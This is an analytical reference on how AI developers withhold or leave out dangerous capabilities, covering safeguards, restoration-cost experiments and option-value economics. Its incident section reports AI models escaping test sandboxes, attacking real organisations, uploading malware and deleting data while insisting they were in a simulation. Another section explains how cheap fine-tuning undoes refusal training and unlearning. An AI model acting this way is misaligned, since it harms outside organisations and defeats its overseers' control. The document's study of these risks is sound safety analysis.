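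Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice an attacker and step in before the damage spreads. The classifiers therefore depend on the 30 days of stored traffic and on someone acting on what they find in it.

The system card for Fable 5.1 also shows that this caution can block defensive coding. The model's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test and blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's, but still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic deliberately kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. A developer that withholds a growing capability may have to keep making its classifiers more accurate just to keep false alarms steady.

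### What it costs to hold a capability

Classifiers and access rules mostly stand between the model and its customers. The company still has a model with the capability, and possessing it carries a holding cost, which can be written for a given year as:

holding cost = (chance of theft × harm from theft) + (chance of misuse × harm from misuse) + (chance of an accident × harm from an accident) + cost of guarding

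The probabilities are guesswork, but the formula helps show what each restriction changes. Better classifiers reduce misuse by customers. They don't affect theft, and they reduce misuse by staff only if the developer also applies them to staff.

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards on the developer's servers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists encrypted weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access among OpenAI's precautions. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run until January 2027, partly to protect model weights better. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved dozens of employees from developing new models to security and monitoring, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution that no incident had prompted.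 The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reports in *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* that Anthropic had also used its own models to search its internal systems, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers with comparable models could have looked for the same flaws.

Someone can also copy part of a capability without access to the weights through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. Anthropic says distillation happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. The company estimates that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A capability that customers can use through a product like Fable is more exposed to distillation than one that only a few partners can use.

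Employees are a different problem because many need the model for their jobs, and some need it without safeguards. A developer can't measure a model's full capabilities while classifiers block the test. The developer therefore has to keep versions without safeguards and either trust or closely monitor the people who use them.

Guarding a model also slows other work. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. In a later account of its safeguards, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company can count part of this as ordinary security spending, but the expense and delays grow as its models get better at breaking out.

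### When the model does the harm

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in July 2026, several models OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability and gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident led Anthropic to check its own tests.

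Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic described a fourth case and a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. The cases involved an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In each test, Anthropic's partner had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake.

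Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task and had been reckless about possible harm.

Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skill during training, but the model still attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The training had left enough skill for a real attack, and the immediate problem was the model's judgement about whom it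 was allowed to attack.

Later tests also suggest that skill and restraint can change separately. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 did not do visibly better than Mythos 5.1, even though Anthropic had left hacking tasks out of its training. Another test used more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity work, so the improvement didn't come from making it worse at hacking. However, it also suspected more often that it was being tested, so its rate outside tests may be higher.

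OpenAI says the product safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. But Anthropic ran its tests without those classifiers, as developers normally do when measuring how dangerous a model can be. Testing which capabilities to withhold can therefore expose a developer to the capabilities it is worried about.

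Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also says that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented these incidents. That is plausible, but isolation is a safeguard that people have to set up correctly every time. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", because the incidents left it less certain.

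### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer could reserve a model for its staff if the model is too dangerous to release to customers. By November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to make this the rule for future frontier models. Mills (2026) reported in Axios, in *AI employees sound alarm*, that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Her account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources and doesn't establish how widely employees hold each view.

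Supporters of internal use can point out that it prevents attacks by customers and still lets the company do useful work with the model. Mills describes one version in which outsiders would get access through products for science, mathematics or business, much as Claude Security gives companies some of the benefit of Mythos. Those who want training to stop doubt that anyone could control a model smarter than its overseers. A researcher told Mills that such a model would be able to trick them, in which case keeping it on the company's own computers would offer little protection.

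An Anthropic spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The 2026 incidents support Anthropic's point, since they happened during testing and some of the models had never been released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. Internal use is often less restricted, and it can include work on the company's own code and on the next model. Keeping a model internal therefore protects well against malicious customers but poorly against the model itself. Anthropic has since decided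 to wait at least two weeks after training a model before using it to help train the next one.

### Why open-weight developers can't withhold

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't screen their requests, reroute them or check who they are, and a little fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals.

A developer also can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it with stronger safeguards on Fable 5. If it had published the weights, people would have kept using their copies, and any new classifier would have protected only those who chose to install it.

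An open-weight developer can hold a model back before publishing it, or publish a weaker model and keep a stronger one on its servers. But once it has published a model's weights, it can no longer withhold any capability they contain.

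## Whether a capability left out of training is gone for good

A developer that leaves a capability out of a model can often add it later by training the model further. Researchers who tried this on small models spent less than $100 on computing time. Their experiments mostly restored knowledge of a subject, so they don't show what it would cost to give a leading model a skill such as writing exploits.

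The restoration cost is everything it takes to give the model the missing capability:

restoration cost = computation + data + skilled work + cost of the delay

Adding a missing capability after training takes computation, data, skilled work and time. The cost of computation is the price of running the processors, and this is the cost researchers have mostly measured. The data may be free, or someone may have to find, buy or create it. The skilled work is fine-tuning the model and checking the result. Delay matters to a company that needs the capability by a certain date, and to an attacker who might be caught before finishing.

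### Protein models trained without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues give the clearest figures for what it costs to restore a capability left out of training. They worked with protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Biologists use these models to study and design proteins, and developers usually publish the weights. Someone could also misuse the models to help design a more dangerous virus, so some developers already remove viral sequences from the training data.

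The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of the popular ESM-2 family. At each size, they trained one model on the full set of about 49.5 million protein sequences and others on filtered versions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, together 4.8% of the data. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, 0.9% of the data.

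Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting hidden amino acids in those proteins, and the effect grew with model size. It also made the larger models worse at predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch each other and how mutations affect viral proteins. The mutation test compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, and a perfect ranking scores 1. From the smallest model to the largest, the average score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

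The damage varied greatly between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. On the mutation test, scores for the influenza family barely moved. A developer worried about one virus therefore can't assume that the average loss across all viruses applies to it.

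Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had removed, and measured how much computation each needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size. The results below are for predicting hidden amino acids after the broadest filter. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations, and prices are based on a rate of 4 dollars an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor.

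| Model size (parameters) | Computation needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

A single rented H100 would finish the largest job in 12 to 20 hours. The original training of that model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, or 19,000 dollars at the same price, by the common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each token. Restoring its performance on viruses therefore took less than half a percent of the computation used to train it.

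The restored models performed almost as well as models trained on unfiltered data. They got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with what they regained. After further training on laboratory measurements of mutations, the largest restored model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on viral proteins.

Fine-tuning restored some of the lost performance even without viral data. Training the largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins raised its score on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, though only 33% on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Still, a biologist who adapts a filtered model for harmless work could partly undo the filter without meaning to.

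These results are limited because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and stopped after 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 was trained for 500,000. The filter's effect was still growing when training stopped, so the capability might be harder to restore in a fully trained model. The tests also measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, which falls short of designing a dangerous one.

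The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Maiwald and colleagues describe a similar earlier experiment in which Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous capabilities. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment whether fine-tuning restored everything the filter had removed or only a small part.

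### Far more durable, and still cheap

Attacking a filtered language model has also taken little compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on 24,453 documents about the target biology. Two passes through the documents took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* describes the models as resisting the attack up to that point, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat that amount as the most fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance.

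Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about 50 dollars. They assume that the roughly 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues report for their attacks, on two Nvidia H200 processors, covers all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be nearer 170 dollars, which is still very little.

Yet O'Brien and colleagues call this the best resistance to tampering that anyone had achieved. That claim is fair even though the price is low, because it compares filtering with earlier safeguards. Safeguards added after pretraining, including refusal training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. At 50 dollars for 10,000 steps, or half a cent per step, breaking one of them would cost a dollar or two. Filtering raised that cost more than tenfold, but it can still be affordable.

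O'Brien and colleagues say of their own result that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the processors, code and expertise to run thousands more. They think good training data will be harder to get than computing time.

### What the low prices leave out

Both sets of experiments started with the missing data already collected. That's reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but less so for biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on part of a research collection that was designed to be fairly harmless and that, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make. They suggest that assembling good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. But nobody knows how good the data would have to be, and a rougher collection might be enough.

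Restoring a capability to the same model can take the developer much less work than it takes an outsider. If the developer kept the documents that its filter removed, it already has the data, whereas an outsider has to work out what is missing and find it.

It is also hard to predict how much fine-tuning a much larger model would need to learn the missing capability. In the protein experiments, larger models needed more fine-tuning because, although they learned faster, they had more lost performance to regain. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training computation. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford used more tokens for larger models, and a smaller share of a much larger training run can still be a larger amount of computation.

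That share also varies widely between experiments. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from the Wikipedia text used to train a model with 254 million parameters. The model then needed between 85 and 92 million tokens of biology, mixed with an equal amount of other text, to regain the lost performance. Together, that is about 5% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the training set, compared with under half a percent for the largest protein model. If a training run cost 100 million dollars, restoring a capability would cost about 5 million dollars at the higher share and less than 500,000 at the lower one. Neither number is a forecast, but the range shows why a price of 80 dollars for a small model is a poor guide to the price for a large one.

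Shilov and colleagues cite some evidence that a model learns a subject less well when the data arrives late. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found little sign of this in models with 800 million parameters. They trained a model without four specialised subjects, then taught it each subject separately using a small set of added weights called an adapter. With about 40 million tokens per subject, the adapted model did roughly as well as models that had seen the same material from the start. The researchers warn that such small amounts of data favour adapters, so the result might not hold for a subject that needs much more training.

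None of these experiments restored a skill that a model normally learns through long reinforcement learning. To teach a model to write exploits, a developer needs realistic practice targets, a reliable way to score attempts, and enough computation for the model to try many times, because showing it the missing documents isn't enough. A company that has never built such a setup could spend far more on it than on a fine-tuning run, and would also need time to build it.

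But the model may already have most of the skill. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic trained without hacking tasks, still wrote more than half as many working Firefox exploits as Mythos 5. If general programming ability provides most of what hacking requires, someone trying to restore the capability only has to train the rest. The effort required would then depend on how hard the rest is to learn, which can't be determined from the fine-tuning experiments on biology.

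### Erasing knowledge after training

A developer that has trained a model on dangerous material can try to erase the knowledge afterwards. One common method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that text on the dangerous subject produces meaningless internal activity, while changing its handling of other text as little as possible. Another, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about what comes next in dangerous text.

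These methods can make a model appear to lack knowledge, but much of that knowledge seems to remain in its weights. The extra training mainly stops the model from using it, and further fine-tuning can undo that without teaching the facts again.

O'Brien and colleagues found good evidence for this by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biology. Circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. The models therefore can't have learned the answers from the Wikipedia text. Those with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along, and an attacker could recover it without any dangerous documents.

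Filtering also held up better than later erasure in direct comparisons, though by different amounts. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU regained its biology knowledge after 13 million tokens of biology text, about a seventh of what the most strictly filtered model needed. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing the removal of individual medical tokens took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. A developer that uses a crude filter may therefore get little more protection than it would from erasing the knowledge later.

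Roland and colleagues needed even less data to reverse most of an erasure. They took a model treated with MaxEnt and fine-tuned it on about half a million tokens per subject.

After ordinary training, researchers struggle to find exactly which parts of a model hold particular knowledge, so trying to delete those parts may be no more reliable than suppressing the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) cites work in which models relearned a subject very quickly after researchers had cut out the neurons that seemed responsible.

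### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Cloud and colleagues avoid the search by deciding before training where the knowledge should go. Normally, every training example can adjust weights throughout the model. Their method, gradient routing, blocks some of those adjustments, so that examples on a chosen subject mostly change one part of the model. They use it to remove a capability in three steps:

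1. Expand the model by adding extra neurons to some of its layers.
2. Train it from scratch. On selected words in texts about the unwanted subject, reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra ones take up the knowledge.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune the model very briefly on other text to repair any damage.

Routing requires labelled data, and a developer could use the same labels to filter the data instead. The advantage of routing is that it can catch related material that nobody labelled. In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activity, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too. They call this absorption. Once part of a model specialises in a subject, it tends to learn from other examples on that subject.

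Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine its knowledge of Spanish to a few parameters that they could then delete. To measure how much the method helps when labels are incomplete, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. A filter using the same labels would have let all 144 million tokens into the training data.

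For their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer (the heads relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 other processing units. Deleting these made the model as hard to restore as the most strictly filtered one, needing 92 million tokens of biology. The method also made the model's general knowledge slightly worse, about as much as giving an ordinary model 5% less training.

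Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. Their model has a shared core and a small removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. During training, a text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. The developer can then switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each. The modules also worked together when the researchers switched them all on, although the model had never trained that way.

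In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the data, and it worked better than filtering when half the labels were missing. The researchers scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the excluded text equally well, so 0 means complete removal and 1 means no removal. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered one 0.85, both far from complete removal. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models do fairly well on any subject because they have learned how language works in general. Both methods removed more as the models grew.

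They also tested whether fine-tuning could bring back the missing subjects, but only with that same half a million tokens. Shilov and colleagues needed more than 80 million tokens to restore a smaller model. The test is therefore evidence of how the modular model resists an attacker with very little data, but not of how much data full restoration would take. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive post-training or work in a model as large as the leading commercial ones. If a dangerous capability depends heavily on useful ones, it may be impossible to put it in its own module.

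When a capability is confined to a module of removable parameters, a developer that keeps the module can restore the capability by switching it back on, with almost no new training. Someone who has only the reduced model must fine-tune it to regain the capability, as they would a model trained on filtered data. While the developer keeps the module, it still has the capability and is withholding it, and a thief who takes the whole model gets the capability too. The developer is in the same position as if it had filtered the data only if it destroys every copy of the module.

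### Who decides whether to restore it

With a closed model, the developer controls the weights and therefore decides whether to restore the capability. It probably has the missing data, and it employs people who know how to train the model, so it can restore the capability as easily as anyone. Customers who can only send requests can't retrain the model.

Someone who steals the weights can train the missing capability into the model, but has to find data, run the fine-tuning and check that it worked. This may take a day if a small model lacks only some public facts, but it could be a serious obstacle if the skill takes extensive reinforcement learning.

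Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide to restore the capability, and the developer can't stop them. The effort and expense may not deter many people for long, because only one person has to restore the capability and publish the new weights. Everyone else can then download that version without needing any dangerous data or knowing how to fine-tune a model.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data needed to restore them. Their results give some support to controlling the data. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, which suggests that training on other viruses can't easily make up for the missing sequences. But many of the relevant sequences are already in public databases, so restrictions would work best on unpublished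 data.

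## What it is worth to be able to decide later

A developer that leaves a capability out of training may later discover that it could have released it safely. It can still add the capability, but it has to pay for the training and wait. A developer that had withheld the same capability could release it at once. People who favour withholding argue that the freedom to decide later is valuable even if the developer never uses it. Economists call this option value, and they developed much of the theory in the 1970s to think about forests and land.

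### Forests and factories

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made a similar case for delaying development of natural land.

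Some invented numbers show why averages mislead. Suppose the road is worth 50, and the forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth 80 or nothing. The forest is worth 40 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. A planner who waits to find out keeps the forest if it is worth 80 and builds the road if it isn't, which is worth 65 on average. Waiting is therefore worth an extra 15, minus whatever the city loses by getting its road late. In general:

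option value = average value of the better choice in each case − value of the choice that is better on average

This can't be negative, because a planner who waits can always ignore what they learned and make the original choice.

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to companies. A company might do better to delay building a factory that looks profitable today, because by next year it will know whether the price of its product has risen or fallen. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) proved that the forest and factory calculations are formally the same. In both, waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

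The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and an opportunity to learn more. A choice that is merely expensive to reverse also creates option value, but less of it.

### Is leaving a capability out irreversible?

People commonly claim that withholding a capability at deployment has option value and never training it has none. The option to release would be worthless if the developer were certain that release would never be safe. Developers often don't know whether better safeguards will make a release safe, so the uncertainty that option value requires is usually present. Option value also depends on the developer learning something by waiting, and it is harder to say whether that will happen.

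The claim is weakest on irreversibility. Publishing a model's weights is the closest thing in AI to felling a forest, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats it as irreversible. Both kinds of restraint avoid that step. A developer that leaves a capability out can still add it later, though it will take longer and cost more, like a planner who keeps the forest but hasn't bought any road-building machinery.

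Training a capability can also be irreversible, because a developer that regrets it can delete the model but can't recall a stolen copy. If theft is likely, leaving the capability out may keep more choices open than withholding it at deployment.

### A simple model

How much a developer loses by leaving a capability out depends on how much it costs to restore. The following model is this reference's own. A developer decides whether to train a capability, and later learns whether releasing it would be safe. If so, it releases the capability. Otherwise it doesn't. The model needs four numbers:

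- *p* is the probability that release turns out to be safe.
- *B* is what a safe release is worth.
- *R* is the cost of restoring a left-out capability, including the loss from delay.
- *h* is the cost of holding the capability while waiting, such as the risk of theft.

The two choices are then worth:

withholding = pB − h

leaving out = p × max(B − R, 0)

The second line contains a maximum because the developer won't restore a capability if that costs more than the release is worth. It also pays *R* only if release turns out to be safe, whereas a developer that withholds pays *h* either way. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

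advantage of withholding = p × min(R, B) − h

Withholding is therefore better only if p × min(R, B) is greater than h. The table uses p = 0.4, B = 100 and h = 3.

| Restoration cost (R) | Withholding, before holding cost | Leaving out | Advantage of withholding, before holding cost | Advantage after holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 38 | 2 | −1 |
| 60 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 21 |
| 100 or more | 40 | 0 | 40 | 37 |

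The two choices are equally good for the developer when restoration costs 7.5. Leaving the capability out is slightly better when restoration costs 5, and withholding it is much better when restoration costs 60.

The common claim is true only in the last row, where restoring the capability would cost at least as much as releasing it is worth. In the other rows, a developer that leaves the capability out loses an option worth pR, which is less than pB.

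This creates a problem for anyone who objects both that a developer can easily restore a left-out capability and that leaving it out sacrifices too much. The easier a capability is to restore, the less permanent its omission is, and the less the developer gives up by leaving it out. A high *R* therefore suits someone who wants a lasting restraint, but not a developer that wants to keep its choices open.

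Researchers have restored knowledge to small models for under $100 of computing time, but the delay could easily cost a company more than the computation. Suppose a release is worth 100, spread evenly over ten months, after which better models replace it. If restoration takes two months, the developer loses 20 even if the work is free. Withholding then has an advantage of 8 before the holding cost, enough to outweigh an *h* of 3. Leaving a capability out therefore makes more sense when the developer would lose little by waiting for it.

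### Whether waiting teaches anything

The model assumes that the developer eventually learns whether release is safe. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption, which he calls independent learning. In their setting, information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Information about AI may arrive this way when other researchers publish better safeguards, but some harms may appear only when people use a system.

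*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) centers on the distinction between "lab learning", in which regulators learn about harms without anyone adopting the technology, and learning by doing, in which wider adoption makes harms more likely to show up. If harms appear only in use, regulators learn nothing about them by keeping the technology from everyone.

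In Gans's model, it can make sense to adopt a technology that will probably prove harmful. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 2 in each period if it is harmful, and has a 60% chance of being harmful. Adopting it fully in the first period loses 0.2 on average but reveals whether it is harmful. There is a 40% chance that it proves harmless and can be kept for the second period, which adds 0.4 on average and makes the total expected gain 0.2. If nobody can reverse the adoption, the expected loss repeats in the second period, for a total of −0.4. The case for learning by release is therefore much weaker for open-weight models than for models that a developer can withdraw from its servers.

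Vetted access is a middle course, because it lets a developer learn from a few closely watched users. How they use the capability may be a poor guide to what criminals would do with it, but it is better than no evidence.

A developer that leaves a capability out may also have more trouble learning whether release would be safe, since it can't test its safeguards against a capability that none of its models have. The simple model assumes that both developers have the same information. If a developer could get that information only by having the capability, one that left it out would never have grounds to restore it, and the advantage of withholding would be pB − h however little restoration cost. In practice, it could learn something from other companies' releases and published research, so the true advantage probably lies between pB − h and the simple model's figure.

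Protection also has to improve in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company trying to reduce the risk of losing control of increasingly capable AI. In the main scenario, putting all the company's computing power into safety research halves the risk about every 2.9 months. The company needs at least 17.2 months of this to bring its final model under a proposed monthly limit on risk. If the research were half as productive, the company would need about 34 months, but the scenario allows only 30 for development. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

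If a developer would learn nothing by waiting, it should decide using what it already knows. Withholding a capability in the hope of releasing it later would then add the holding cost but no option value.

### Mistakes, pressure and other people's losses

A developer may misread what it learns. Gans's formula for updating beliefs shows how little a trial can prove when it finds no danger. Suppose a capability has a 60% chance of being dangerous to release, and a trial would expose the danger half the time. If the trial finds nothing, the chance of danger falls only to 43%, so a developer that takes the result as proof of safety will make a serious mistake almost half the time.

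To include such mistakes in the simple model, suppose releasing a dangerous capability causes 100 units of harm and the developer wrongly approves one dangerous capability in ten. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6. Leaving the capability out of training doesn't avoid this loss if the developer would restore and release it on the same evidence. It helps only if restoring the capability is expensive enough to make the developer give up or check again.

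A developer might also be unable to withhold a capability it has trained. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning by the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a staged decision is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a meaningful decision still to make. If customers and investors would force a release whatever the test results, the developer would have no meaningful decision left. With the same numbers, withholding would then be worth 40 − 60 − 3 = −23, which is part of the case for a developer binding itself in advance.

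The person making the choice may not be the one harmed by it. If someone steals a model and uses it against a hospital, much of the damage falls on people outside the company. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that companies adopt a new technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does to society. In the example with R = 5, the holding cost is 3 and the option is worth 2, so withholding the capability causes an overall loss of 1. But if the developer bears only a third of the holding cost, it loses 1 and keeps an option worth 2, so it will withhold the capability anyway.

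The developer's private benefits can also distort its choice. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue, its data on how people use the model and its control over the products built on it. The company keeps these benefits even if restricting access does not improve security. Commey also describes the opposite problem, in which a company releases too much because openness wins it users while others suffer the misuse.

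### Using a capability without releasing it

So far the model has treated a withheld capability as worthless until release. Yet a developer can use it in the meantime, or let a few partners use it. If *u* is what this is worth, then:

advantage of withholding = p × min(R, B) + u − h

With a restoration cost of 5 and a holding cost of 3, withholding is now better if *u* is more than 1. If *u* is greater than *h*, training the capability is worthwhile even for a developer certain it will never release it. The formula needs a limit, however, because a developer that left out such a useful capability could restore it immediately, and so can't lose more than *R* by its original choice.

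The best-known example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and committed $100 million in usage credits. It could therefore earn money from the model without releasing it generally. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

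Later figures are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The number comes from a survey of a limited group of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

Only the vulnerabilities that an unrestricted model would have missed should count towards *u*. The security writer Bruce Schneier disputes that there are many. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic's tests give him some support, since Opus 5 seemed to find vulnerabilities about as often as Mythos 5. But Mythos Preview came out earlier, so its partners may have gained several months.

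Finding a vulnerability also protects nobody until someone fixes it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 vulnerabilities found and 217 fixed, or about 0.6%, in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger is separate from the partner survey, so it can't show how many of the 129,000 remain open. There are too few people to keep up with checking the reports. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding vulnerabilities towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the repaired software into use.

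Some defensive work also reduces the risk of keeping a capability in reserve. For example, Anthropic's search of its own internal systems presumably made its weights harder to steal. Sharing a model with partners can increase the risk, because each new user is another possible source of misuse or leaks.

How much protection partners get from early access depends on whether they can use it before attackers obtain something similar. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they do:

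chance of protection in time = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)t))

Here *d* is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, *a* is the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a comparable model, and *t* is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of success. A longer head start barely helps, because attackers will usually have caught up long before it ends. If defenders take about five months and attackers just over a year, the same one-year head start has about a 70% chance. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. But if repairs are as slow as Anthropic's ledger suggests, early access adds much less to *u* than you would expect from the number of discoveries, and the growing list of unfixed vulnerabilities is worth stealing.

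## When it helps to be unable to release

The freedom to decide later has option value, but it can be a weakness in a contest because rivals plan around what they expect a developer to do. If a developer could release a dangerous capability, others may not believe that it won't.

### Commitment and time inconsistency

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how someone can gain by giving up a choice. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at 20,000 dollars and wants to pay 16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will lose 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000 for the house. Paying 17,000 would now cost him 22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather have 16,000 than keep the house, he has to accept. Schelling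 called this move a commitment. It works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer can't get out of it.

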